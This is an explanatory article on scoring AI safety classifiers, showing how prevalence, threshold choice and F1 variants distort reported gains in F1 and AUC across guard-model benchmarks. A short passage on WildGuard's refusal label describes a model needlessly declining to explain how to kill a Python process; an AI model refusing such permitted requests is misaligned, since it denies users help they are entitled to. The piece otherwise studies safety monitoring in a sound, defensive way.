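# Comparing safety classifiers fairly: what small gains in F1 and AUC mean

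## Safety classifiers and how they are scored

A safety classifier labels a prompt, a reply or an agent's step as harmful or harmless. Companies put these classifiers around their large language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not, so far, held up well against determined attackers. Papers that introduce a new safety classifier usually include a table of scores, in which the new system often beats an older one by a point or two of F1 or AUC. Both scores summarize how well a classifier tells harmful items from harmless ones, and a point is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. How much a one-point gain means depends on how the score was produced, including the kind of classifier used.

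### Before, after and inside the model

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the most common arrangement, in which one or more classifiers judge the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, and the system blocks the request or issues a warning if the verdict is "unsafe". A classifier can also check the model's reply before the user sees it. Most open classifiers of this sort need the complete reply, which fits badly with chatbots that show their text as they write it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) therefore describes two versions of one system, one that judges finished text and one that judges the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word) as the model generates it.

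Classifiers that work on text in this way are called guard models. A guard model is a language model or text encoder that developers have trained or prompted to act as a safety classifier, and it is separate from the model it protects. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters.

An activation probe works inside the monitored model. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version, a linear probe. For a text of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ at one chosen layer, training finds a weight vector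 w and an offset b, and the score is

s = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If s exceeds a threshold τ, the system can step in instead of letting the model carry on.

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model because it uses activations the model computes anyway, whereas monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, while a guard model works with any model that takes text. Operators can also combine the two. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a prompted language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either component alone, though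 the error bars were wide.

### How a score arises

Most classifiers produce a number, which is then turned into a verdict. A text encoder with a classification layer on top outputs a probability directly. Some moderation services return one probability per category of harm, and a researcher who wants a single score has to combine them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took the highest in *Llama Guard*, so a text with 0.1 for hate, 0.7 for violence and 0.2 for sexual content gets 0.7.

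A generative guard writes its verdict as text, so its score must be derived separately. Inan and colleagues at Meta trained Llama Guard to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe" and used the probability of that first token. In the conversion Chu and colleagues describe, the score is p if the guard writes "unsafe" with probability p, and 1 − p if it writes "safe" with probability p. A "safe" at 0.93 therefore becomes a score of 0.07, and a "safe" at 0.55 becomes 0.45. The operator sees "safe" for both texts, but the second is much closer to being flagged.

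Some systems return no score. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including the commercial services Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, and left out every metric that needs a score because services like these do not expose one. Inan and colleagues had the same problem two years earlier, when Azure returned only a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, which allows six thresholds, and GPT-4, prompted to act as a moderator, returned only its answer. Some guards also lack a single score by design. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a system that uses hard decision rules to combine several predictions into a verdict, such as the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy (the trick a prompt uses to get round a model's safety training).

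Another reason Kang and colleagues left scores out is that they saw no clear evidence that a guard's token probabilities are calibrated. If they were, about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 would be harmful. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to read the score as a likelihood of harm, but a weaker reason not to vary the threshold, which only requires the scores to put the texts in a useful order.

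### One threshold, four counts

The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. Once the threshold is fixed, each item in a test set falls into one of four cells. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
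| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table, and the usual measures are ratios of its cells.

- Prevalence, written π, is the share of harmful items in the test set or in real traffic: 100/1,000 = 0.10.
- Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45/900 = 0.05.
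- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80/125 = 0.64.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with "harmful" as the class to be found:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 1.024 / 1.44 = 0.711.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items the classifier gets right, is 935/1,000 = 0.935 here. This is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that never flags anything would score 0.90.

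The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that are flagged, which is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are wrong because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Recall and the false-alarm rate each use a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on prevalence, and so does F1, which is calculated from precision and recall.

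### Moving the threshold

The pair of recall and false-alarm rate that a threshold produces is an operating point. The classifier above operates at a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Its owner can move it without any retraining. With invented but plausible counts, the same scores might give this:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
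| 0.9 | 55 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 180 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows both rates at every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. It runs from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Scores that carry no information give a diagonal line, while a good classifier's curve bends towards the top left corner. AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A service that answers only yes or no provides a single point on this plot rather than a curve.

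A classifier's operating point can shift a lot depending on how its labels are interpreted. Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial texts as harmful, and its loose mode counts them as harmless. Harsh and colleagues scored the 4-billion-parameter version in both modes on 79,331 texts. Switching from loose to strict raised recall from 0.468 to 0.840 and lowered precision from 0.891 to 0.688. Their counts imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.07 to about 0.46. Because they rank guards by recall, the switch moved the model from tenth place to first.

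A guard's default threshold may also work poorly on a new test set. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that the smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.749 on a test of compliance with rules. Recalibrating the threshold with ten example pairs raised its F1 from 0.265 to 0.580.

A probe's threshold can also stop giving the chosen false-alarm rate when a developer updates the monitored model, because the update shifts the model's activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that released updates changed the false-alarm rate but had little effect on AUROC, so checking AUROC alone missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back, on average, to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

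### Three tasks and their test sets

Papers on guard models score them on up to three tasks: detecting whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model refused. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat prompts and replies as separate moderation tasks. They noted that users mostly ask for information and the model mostly provides it. A harmful prompt followed by a polite refusal counts as positive on the prompt task and negative on the reply task.

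Refusal needs its own label. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why with the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). A model that answers has written something harmless, and so has a model that declines because it mistakes the question for a request about violence. Only a refusal label can distinguish the helpful reply from the needlessly cautious one. The guard trained in the paper, also called WildGuard, covers all three tasks.

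Papers tend to reuse the same few public test sets. The counts below are from the evaluation by Rao and colleagues, who used only part of BeaverTails and SafeRLHF to reduce costs.

| Task | Test set | Harmless | Harmful | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 0.13 |
| Prompt | OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 0.31 |
| Prompt | AegisSafetyTest | 126 | 233 | 0.65 |
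| Prompt | SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Prompt | HarmBench (prompts) | 0 | 239 | 1.00 |
| Prompt | WildGuardTest | 946 | 810 | 0.46 |
| Reply | HarmBench (replies) | 329 | 273 | 0.45 |
| Reply | BeaverTails | 1,288 | 1,733 | 0.57 |
| Reply | SafeRLHF | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Reply | XSTest with replies | 368 | 78 | 0.17 |
| Reply | WildGuardTest | 1,467 | 299 | 0.17 |

The sets also differ in origin. ToxicChat consists of requests that real users typed into a public chatbot demo. SimpleSafetyTests is 100 hand-written prompts on topics such as self-harm and scams. HarmBench began as a test of how well models withstand jailbreaks, and XSTest is known for questions that only sound dangerous. Two of the prompt sets contain no harmless items, so a classifier cannot raise a false alarm on them. The XSTest row needs some caution because the running text of *WildGuard* gives the two counts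 the other way round, with 368 harmful replies and 78 harmless ones.

For refusal, Rao and colleagues use WildGuardTest (597 refusals and 1,180 compliant replies) and XSTest with replies (178 and 271).

These sets are still in use. *ConsisGuard* (2026) evaluates on five prompt sets and five reply sets, all from the table, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a newer version of Aegis and a set of reasoning traces. Other papers use many more sets. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), for example, whose guard also handles images, video and audio, uses 24 prompt sets and 8 reply sets and summarizes the results as an average F1 weighted by the size of each set.

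### What a reported gain is

A reported gain is a difference between two numbers, and each of the two depends on a model, a threshold, a test set, the labels on that set and a metric. In symbols, with M for the metric, f for the model, τ for the threshold, D for the test set and y for its labels:

gain = M(f_new, τ_new, D, y) − M(f_old, τ_old, D, y).

Chu and colleagues adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage to make TWGuard. On 665 prompts, a fifth of them harmful, F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965, a gain of 28.9 points. The gain came from missed harmful prompts falling from 58 to 8 and false alarms from 14 to 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on any single threshold, rose by 31.6 points.

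That gain is large and appears on every metric. Smaller gains can change sign with the threshold. In the Qwen team's own results, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's F1 on ToxicChat is 12.0 points higher than WildGuard's in loose mode but 1.9 points lower in strict mode. On the first Aegis set, it is 2.0 points higher in strict mode but 13.4 points lower in loose mode. The team's reported average for Qwen3Guard uses the better mode on each test set.

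## What a gain in F1 means

F1 depends on the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate at its threshold, and on the prevalence of harmful items in the test set. Prevalence depends on how the set's creators assembled it, so the same improvement in a classifier can add ten points of F1 on one set and two on another.

### F1 as a function of prevalence

Write TP for the number of harmful items the classifier flags, FN for the number it misses and FP for its false alarms. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). Their harmonic mean simplifies to the form used by Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*:

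F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Harmless items that the classifier correctly lets pass do not appear in it. Now divide each count by the total number of items. TP becomes π·TPR, FN becomes π(1 − TPR), and FP becomes (1 − π)·FPR, which gives

F1 = 2π·TPR / ( π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)·FPR ).

For the confusion table in the first section, with π = 0.10, a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, this is 0.16/0.225 = 0.711, as before. The formula also works in reverse. Many papers give F1 and recall but no false-alarm rate, and a reader who knows the prevalence can recover it:

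FPR = π(2·TPR/F1 − 1 − TPR) / (1 − π).

In an invented example with three classifiers, B has higher recall than A at the same false-alarm rate, and C has the same recall as A at half the false-alarm rate.

| Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 at 50% harmful | F1 at 10% harmful | F1 at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.137 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.866 | 0.613 | 0.143 |
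| C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.865 | 0.711 | 0.237 |

On the balanced set, B and C have about the same F1, a little over two points above A's. At 1% prevalence, B's lead over A shrinks to 0.6 points, while C's grows to 10. Among 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, A catches 80 harmful prompts and B catches 84, and each raises 990 false alarms. C catches 80 and raises 495. False alarms make up most of F1's denominator at this prevalence, so halving them raises F1 much more than catching four more harmful prompts does.

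Real guard models behave the same way. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, where 54.7% of the texts are harmful, Qwen3Guard's F1 rises from 0.613 in loose mode to 0.756 in strict mode. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same on traffic where 1% of the texts are harmful, switching from loose to strict mode would lower F1 from 0.113 to 0.035. The two modes would have equal F1 if about 30% of the texts were harmful.

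Harsh and colleagues also varied prevalence within the test set. Most of their texts have an automatic toxicity score and count as harmful if that score exceeds a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.3, 90.6% of the test set counts as harmful, and their five leading guards rank by F1 as Qwen3Guard (0.819), Nemotron Safety, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian (0.692). With the cut-off at 0.7, 24.5% counts as harmful and the order is exactly reversed, from Granite Guardian (0.553) down to Qwen3Guard (0.494). Changing the cut-off also changes which texts count as harmful, so prevalence may not explain the whole reversal. But the formula predicts a shift in this direction, because at the default cut-off Qwen3Guard has the highest recall and the highest false-alarm rate of the five, and Granite Guardian has the lowest of both.

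### What one point buys

Either of two reductions in errors would raise classifier A's F1 by one point on 10,000 prompts.

| | 50% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in the set | 5,000 | 100 |
| Catch more harm | 83 more (recall 0.80 to 0.817) | 6 more (recall 0.80 to 0.863) |
| Or raise fewer false alarms | 111 fewer (rate 0.10 to 0.078) | 80 fewer (rate 0.10 to 0.092) |

On the balanced set a point is worth either 83 more catches or 111 fewer false alarms, so the two kinds of error count for roughly the same. On the rare set six more catches are worth the same as 80 fewer false alarms. There is a simple rule behind this. Let H be the number of harmful items in the set and c the number the classifier flags. Then 2TP + FP + FN is the same as H + c, and

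F1 = 2TP / (H + c).

For small changes, one more catch raises F1 by as much as removing 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. That is 1.4 false alarms when F1 is 0.842 and 13.6 when it is 0.137. This ratio depends on the classifier's current F1, not on how much damage each kind of error does, so an operator has to weigh that damage separately.

### The score for flagging everything

A classifier that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1. Putting both into the formula gives

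F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π).

A rule that flags every item has an F1 of 0.020 at 1% prevalence, 0.182 at 10%, 0.667 at 50% and 0.947 at 90%. At 90%, classifiers A, B and C all score lower than this rule, with F1 scores of 0.883, 0.908 and 0.886.

Lipton and colleagues prove that an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same score, maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare harmful items are. If a share π of the items is harmful, this gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π) without any information about the texts. A classifier's margin over that baseline is therefore more meaningful than its margin over zero.

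In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that run on ordinary processors with neural ones that need graphics cards. One of their test sets draws on five sources of jailbreak prompts that they kept out of training. On that set, PromptGuard, a small text encoder that Meta released to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, reached an F1 of 0.984, the highest of the six ready-made guards they tried.

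The set has 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so 97.0% of the prompts are harmful. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2 × 3,196 / (3,196 + 3,296) = 0.985. PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless prompts, and its F1 implies that it missed between one and seven harmful ones, so it did slightly worse than flagging everything. Majhi and colleagues point out both the score for flagging everything and the 100 false alarms, but readers would miss that warning in a comparison table that copied only the F1 scores.

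On the main test set, where 53.5% of the prompts are harmful, PromptGuard again flagged nearly everything, including 95% of the harmless prompts. Its F1 was 0.703, while flagging every prompt would score 0.697. Most of the 28-point difference between PromptGuard's F1 scores on the two test sets comes from their different shares of harmful prompts.

At 97% prevalence, flagging everything scores only 1.5 points below a perfect F1, so ranking systems by small differences in F1 can mislead. Mamba-130M, a compact neural classifier that Majhi and colleagues trained, scores 0.981 on the same set, 0.3 points below PromptGuard. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 97.5% of the harmful prompts and let through about 59 of the 100 harmless ones. Because PromptGuard let through no harmless prompts, most operators would choose Mamba-130M, although its false-alarm rate is uncertain with only 100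 harmless prompts.

The same check is useful on less extreme sets. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, where 54.7% of the texts are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.707, higher than 8 of their 14 guards. Scoring below that does not make a guard useless. ShieldGemma, with an F1 of 0.586, catches 45% of the harmful texts and, judging by its precision, flags about 12% of the harmless ones, so it clearly distinguishes between them to some extent. Its threshold is much too high for a good F1 on that set.

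Comparisons between tasks also need a check for differences in prevalence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 guard models on prompts, on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and on final replies, and concludes that the reasoning is hardest to judge. The strongest guard on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard with 8 billion parameters, has an F1 of 0.883 on prompts, 0.861 on replies and 0.843 on reasoning. But 57% of the prompts are harmful and only 46% of the reasoning texts, so flagging everything would score 0.726 on prompts and 0.630 on reasoning. Suppose a guard has a recall of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 on both. Its F1 falls from 0.883 on prompts to 0.856 on reasoning with no loss of skill, which is about two thirds of YuFeng-XGuard's drop. The gap between replies and reasoning is safer evidence that reasoning is harder to judge, because their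 prevalence is almost equal (45% and 46%). WildGuard's fall from 0.864 on prompts to 0.596 on reasoning is also safer evidence, because it is far larger than the difference in prevalence could produce.

### Test sets with only harmful items

When every item is harmful, precision is 1 as long as the classifier flags something, so F1 depends only on recall (TPR) and equals 2·TPR/(1 + TPR). A recall of 0.50 gives an F1 of 0.667, a recall of 0.80 gives 0.889, and flagging everything gives 1.

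*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) introduced its 100 prompts to test whether chat models answer dangerous requests, so the set includes no harmless ones. Papers on guard models have since reused the prompts as a classification test. A guard that misses one of the 100 has an F1 of 0.995, and a guard that misses two has 0.990. A gain from 0.99 to 1.00 on this set is therefore a difference of two prompts, and the score doesn't show whether the better guard would also flag harmless prompts.

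HarmBench, the other all-harmful prompt set in the first section, has 239 prompts, so one point of F1 near the top of the scale corresponds to between four and five prompts. Averaging F1 over several benchmarks does not remove the weakness of these sets.

### Thresholds tuned for F1

A system can also gain F1 because someone chose its threshold well. The classifier with three possible thresholds in the first section has an F1 of 0.671 at 0.9, 0.711 at 0.5 and 0.499 at 0.2, even though the scores it assigns are the same in all three cases. A paper that compared this classifier at 0.5 with an identical copy at 0.9 would report a gain of four points.

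Lipton and colleagues prove that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve. An informal argument starts from F1 = 2TP/(H + c). Flagging one more item with score s adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2s to the numerator, because a calibrated score s means the item is harmful with probability s. This raises F1 if the ratio of the added amounts, 2s/1, is higher than the current F1, that is, if s > F1/2. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.80 should therefore flag everything above 0.40. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold never exceeds 0.5, the usual default.

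Whether the F1-optimal rule flags an item depends on the other items in the set. Lipton and colleagues consider an item with a 0.1 chance of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the set, the rule flags the item. If the set is large and every other item has a 0.5 chance, the best F1 is near 2/3 and the threshold is near 1/3, so the rule does not flag it. A threshold that is optimal for F1 on a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for traffic with a different mix of items.

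Tuning the threshold can raise F1 substantially. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes a test on 100,000 artificial, highly imbalanced examples. Without threshold tuning, the best F1 was 58.0%, from a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both). With tuning, the same type of classifier reached 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data. Tuning added these 9.5 points without changing the ranking of the examples.

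Majhi and colleagues chose a threshold for LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees, by trying values from 0.05 to 0.95 on validation data and keeping the one with the best score. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.15 on a toxicity dataset to 0.68 on a combined one. A threshold of 0.68 would be very unlikely with calibrated scores, so LightGBM's scores were probably not calibrated, and there would have been no particular reason to use the default of 0.5. The methods section describes this search only for LightGBM. On the main jailbreak test, LightGBM scores 0.968 and the best SVM scores 0.964, and part of that 0.4-point difference could come from the search. Tuning both systems on the same validation data would show whether it does.

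The data used to tune the threshold also has to be separate from the test data and large enough. Lipton and colleagues describe a winner's curse, in which the threshold that looks best on a sample does so partly by luck and performs worse on new data. F1 is especially prone to this when positives are rare. In their analysis of an uninformative classifier, a very high threshold that flags a single item can get the best F1 by chance until the sample exceeds roughly (1 − π)/π² items, where π is the prevalence of positives. That is 90 items at 10% prevalence and 9,900 at 1%.

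### Macro, micro and weighted F1

So far F1 has meant the F1 of the harmful class. We can also calculate F1 with "harmless" as the class to be found, and several common scores combine the two.

- Macro F1 is the plain average of the two class scores.
- A second formula, also called macro F1, first averages precision over the classes, then averages recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.
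- Weighted F1 is the average of the class scores with each class weighted by its share of the test set.
- Micro F1 pools the counts of both classes before it calculates anything. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that when each item has exactly one label this is the same number as accuracy.

The table gives all of them for the confusion table in the first section and for classifier A at 1% prevalence.

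| Score | First-section example, 10% harmful | Classifier A, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the harmful class | 0.711 | 0.137 |
| F1 of the harmless class | 0.963 | 0.946 |
| Macro F1, average of class scores | 0.837 | 0.542 |
| Macro F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.840 | 0.658 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.935 | 0.899 |

A paper that writes only "F1" could mean any row except perhaps the second. Weighted and micro F1 are the least useful where harm is rare, because they mostly reflect performance on the harmless class. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that never flags anything has a micro F1 of 0.990 and a weighted F1 of 0.985, both well above A's. Weighted F1 can also fall when a classifier corrects a mistake, as Opitz proves.

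The two macro F1 formulas differ by 0.3 points in the left column and 11.6 in the right. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that computing F1 from averaged precision and recall never gives a lower score than averaging the F1 scores of the classes, and can give one almost 50 points higher. The gap is widest when the errors are all of one type. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 items right, 100 in each class, and makes 10,000 errors, all of the same type. Averaging the class F1 scores gives 0.020, while using averaged precision and recall gives 0.505. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another example, shifting verdicts towards one class raises the F1 computed from averaged precision and recall from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average of the class F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48.

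Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores of each class, and ask authors at least to state their formula. Stating it matters because *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview for people choosing a metric, instead defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

Majhi and colleagues mix macro F1 with harmful-class F1 in their results on toxic comments. Their table lists LightGBM at 0.674, ahead of an SVM at 0.603 and two fine-tuned language models at about 0.60, and they call it the best of the classifiers that need little compute. But according to a footnote, LightGBM's number is a macro F1, whereas the others are F1 of the harmful class. LightGBM's accuracy of 88.5% and recall of 49.8%, on data with 8% toxic comments, imply a harmful-class F1 of about 0.41, which puts it 19 points behind the SVM instead of in first place. LightGBM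 would also trail if macro F1 were used throughout, because the SVM would then have about 0.79.

People often choose macro F1 because the classes are unequal in size, and Opitz collects several papers that give this reason. Averaging the class scores does keep the large class from dominating the small one, but macro F1 still depends on prevalence because the precision within each class score changes with the class proportions. Macro recall is independent of prevalence, and with two classes it equals (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so A, B and C score 0.850, 0.870 and 0.875 on any test set where their TPR and FPR stay the same.

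Some classifiers assign several categories of harm at once, and papers then combine the results into one F1 score. Micro F1 pools the counts of all categories, so common categories influence it most, and it no longer equals accuracy. Rare categories have more influence on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, one that applies to 50% of items and one that applies to 10%. A classifier that flags every item for both labels has a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect performance on the rare label alone raises this to about 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common label alone.

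Tuning for macro F1 can then make a classifier assign rare labels to many items they don't fit. When Lipton and colleagues tuned a system that assigns subject headings to medical articles, it put several very rare headings, including "Platypus", on more than a third of the test documents. The classifier had no useful information about platypuses, so the best policy for macro F1 was to assign that heading to many documents. Tuning a guard for macro F1 could cause the same error with a rare category of harm that the guard cannot recognize.

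### F1 or recall as the headline

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging harmless content. Their results give this argument some support. GPT-OSS Safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, has a precision of 0.807 but misses 75% of the harmful texts, and no level of precision makes up for that if the guard is the only protection. Recall also has the technical advantage of not depending on the prevalence of harmful texts.

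But a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and would top their table. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so on its own it can't distinguish a better classifier from a lower threshold. Qwen3Guard ranks first with a recall of 0.840 and Nemotron Safety second with 0.773, but Nemotron Safety has the higher F1, 0.761 to 0.756. The reported precision implies that Qwen3Guard catches about 2,900 more harmful texts than Nemotron Safety and raises about 5,300 more false alarms. At the same rates, in 10,000 texts of which 100 are harmful, it would catch seven more and raise nearly 1,500 more false alarms. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline texts than this benchmark, so the real number of extra false alarms would be lower.

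F1 at least penalizes false alarms. Wu and colleagues call it a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments because a guard with a high F1 blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. That description is fair for their own test set, where roughly half the items are harmful. It fails for PromptGuard on a set where 97% of the items were harmful: PromptGuard had an F1 of 0.984 but let no safe content pass. Wu and colleagues also define the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful items missed as separate measures, and reporting those two numbers would have made PromptGuard's failure obvious.

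*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar disagreement in medical imaging, where published scores often had little to do with clinical use. It recommends describing the application first, including what matters to its users and how unequal the classes are, and choosing metrics based on that description. For a safety classifier, this favours reporting recall, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence of the test set. Readers can calculate F1 from those three numbers, or substitute the prevalence of their own traffic, but they can't work out any of the three from F1 alone.

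## What a gain in AUC means

F1 measures a classifier's performance at one threshold. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, so it does not depend on the threshold or the share of harmful items. But an operator still has to pick a threshold, and when AUC rises by one point, recall at that threshold may rise a lot, barely change or even fall.

### Counting pairs

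Suppose a classifier gives eight prompts these scores:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | harmless | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, three harmful and five harmless prompts make 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts scored 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore four harmless prompts, and the one scored 0.55 outscores three. That puts 11 pairs in the right order, so AUC is 11/15, or about 0.733.

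The area under the ROC curve is the same number. Lowering the threshold flags the prompts in the table from left to right. Each harmful prompt raises the curve by 1/3, and each harmless one moves it right by 1/5. These steps divide the plot into 15 equal rectangles, one for each pair, and 11 of them lie under the curve.

If two neighbours in the list are in the wrong order, swapping them corrects exactly one pair. With n₊ harmful and n₋ harmless items, this adds 1/(n₊ × n₋) to AUC wherever the swap happens, as Beam (2023) explains in *Resolving power*. On a test set with 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, a one-point gain means that 900 more of the 90,000 pairs are in the right order.

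Prevalence doesn't affect AUC because it changes the number of pairs but not the share ranked in the right order. With ten copies of each harmless prompt, the example would have 110 correct pairs out of 150, still an AUC of 0.733. A classifier's AUC on a balanced benchmark therefore also applies to traffic with 1% harmful prompts, provided that both contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts. A test set with no harmless prompts, such as SimpleSafetyTests, has no pairs, so AUC can't be calculated.

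This independence also means that AUC doesn't reflect the number of errors. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that when negatives are very common, a large number of false positives may raise the false-alarm rate only slightly. With a million harmless prompts, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 10,000 false alarms.

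AUC also doesn't depend on where the scores lie on the scale. If a guard scored every harmless prompt between 0.6 and 0.7 and every harmful prompt above 0.7, its AUC would be 1, but it would flag every prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

When a guard answers only yes or no, many pairs are tied, and its AUC equals (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is the macro recall from the previous section. The classifier with three possible thresholds in the first section has an AUC of about 0.93 if straight lines connect its operating points. If it returned only yes-or-no answers at the threshold of 0.5, its AUC would be (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. A paper that compares a probe's scores with a guard's yes-or-no answers can therefore show a gain of several points that comes only from the output format.

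AUC is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, with each rate counted equally (Hand, 2009, *Measuring classifier performance*). Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of this range, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to AUC. Half of the range is false-alarm rates above 50%, which would be useless for almost any safety classifier.

### Converting AUC into recall

Getting from AUC to recall at a given false-alarm rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

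AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only 1% of harmless scores exceed 2.326, so with the threshold there,

recall at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.326).

This works even if the raw scores aren't normal, as long as some order-preserving transformation makes them normal, because both quantities depend only on the order of the items.

The table shows what a one-point gain in AUC corresponds to under this model. "Misordered pairs removed" is the relative error reduction, the gain in AUC divided by the older classifier's 1 − AUC.

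| AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Extra catches per 1,000 harmful items | Misordered pairs removed | Misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.128 to 0.139 | 11 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.304 to 0.334 | 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.500 to 0.559 | 59 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.718 to 0.832 | 114 | 50% | 40% |

A gain of 0.01 in AUC near the top of the scale adds about ten times as many catches as the same gain at 0.80. Relative error reduction is also larger near the top, but it overstates the benefit at this operating point. Going from 0.80 to 0.81 removes 5% of the ranking errors but only about 1% of the misses.

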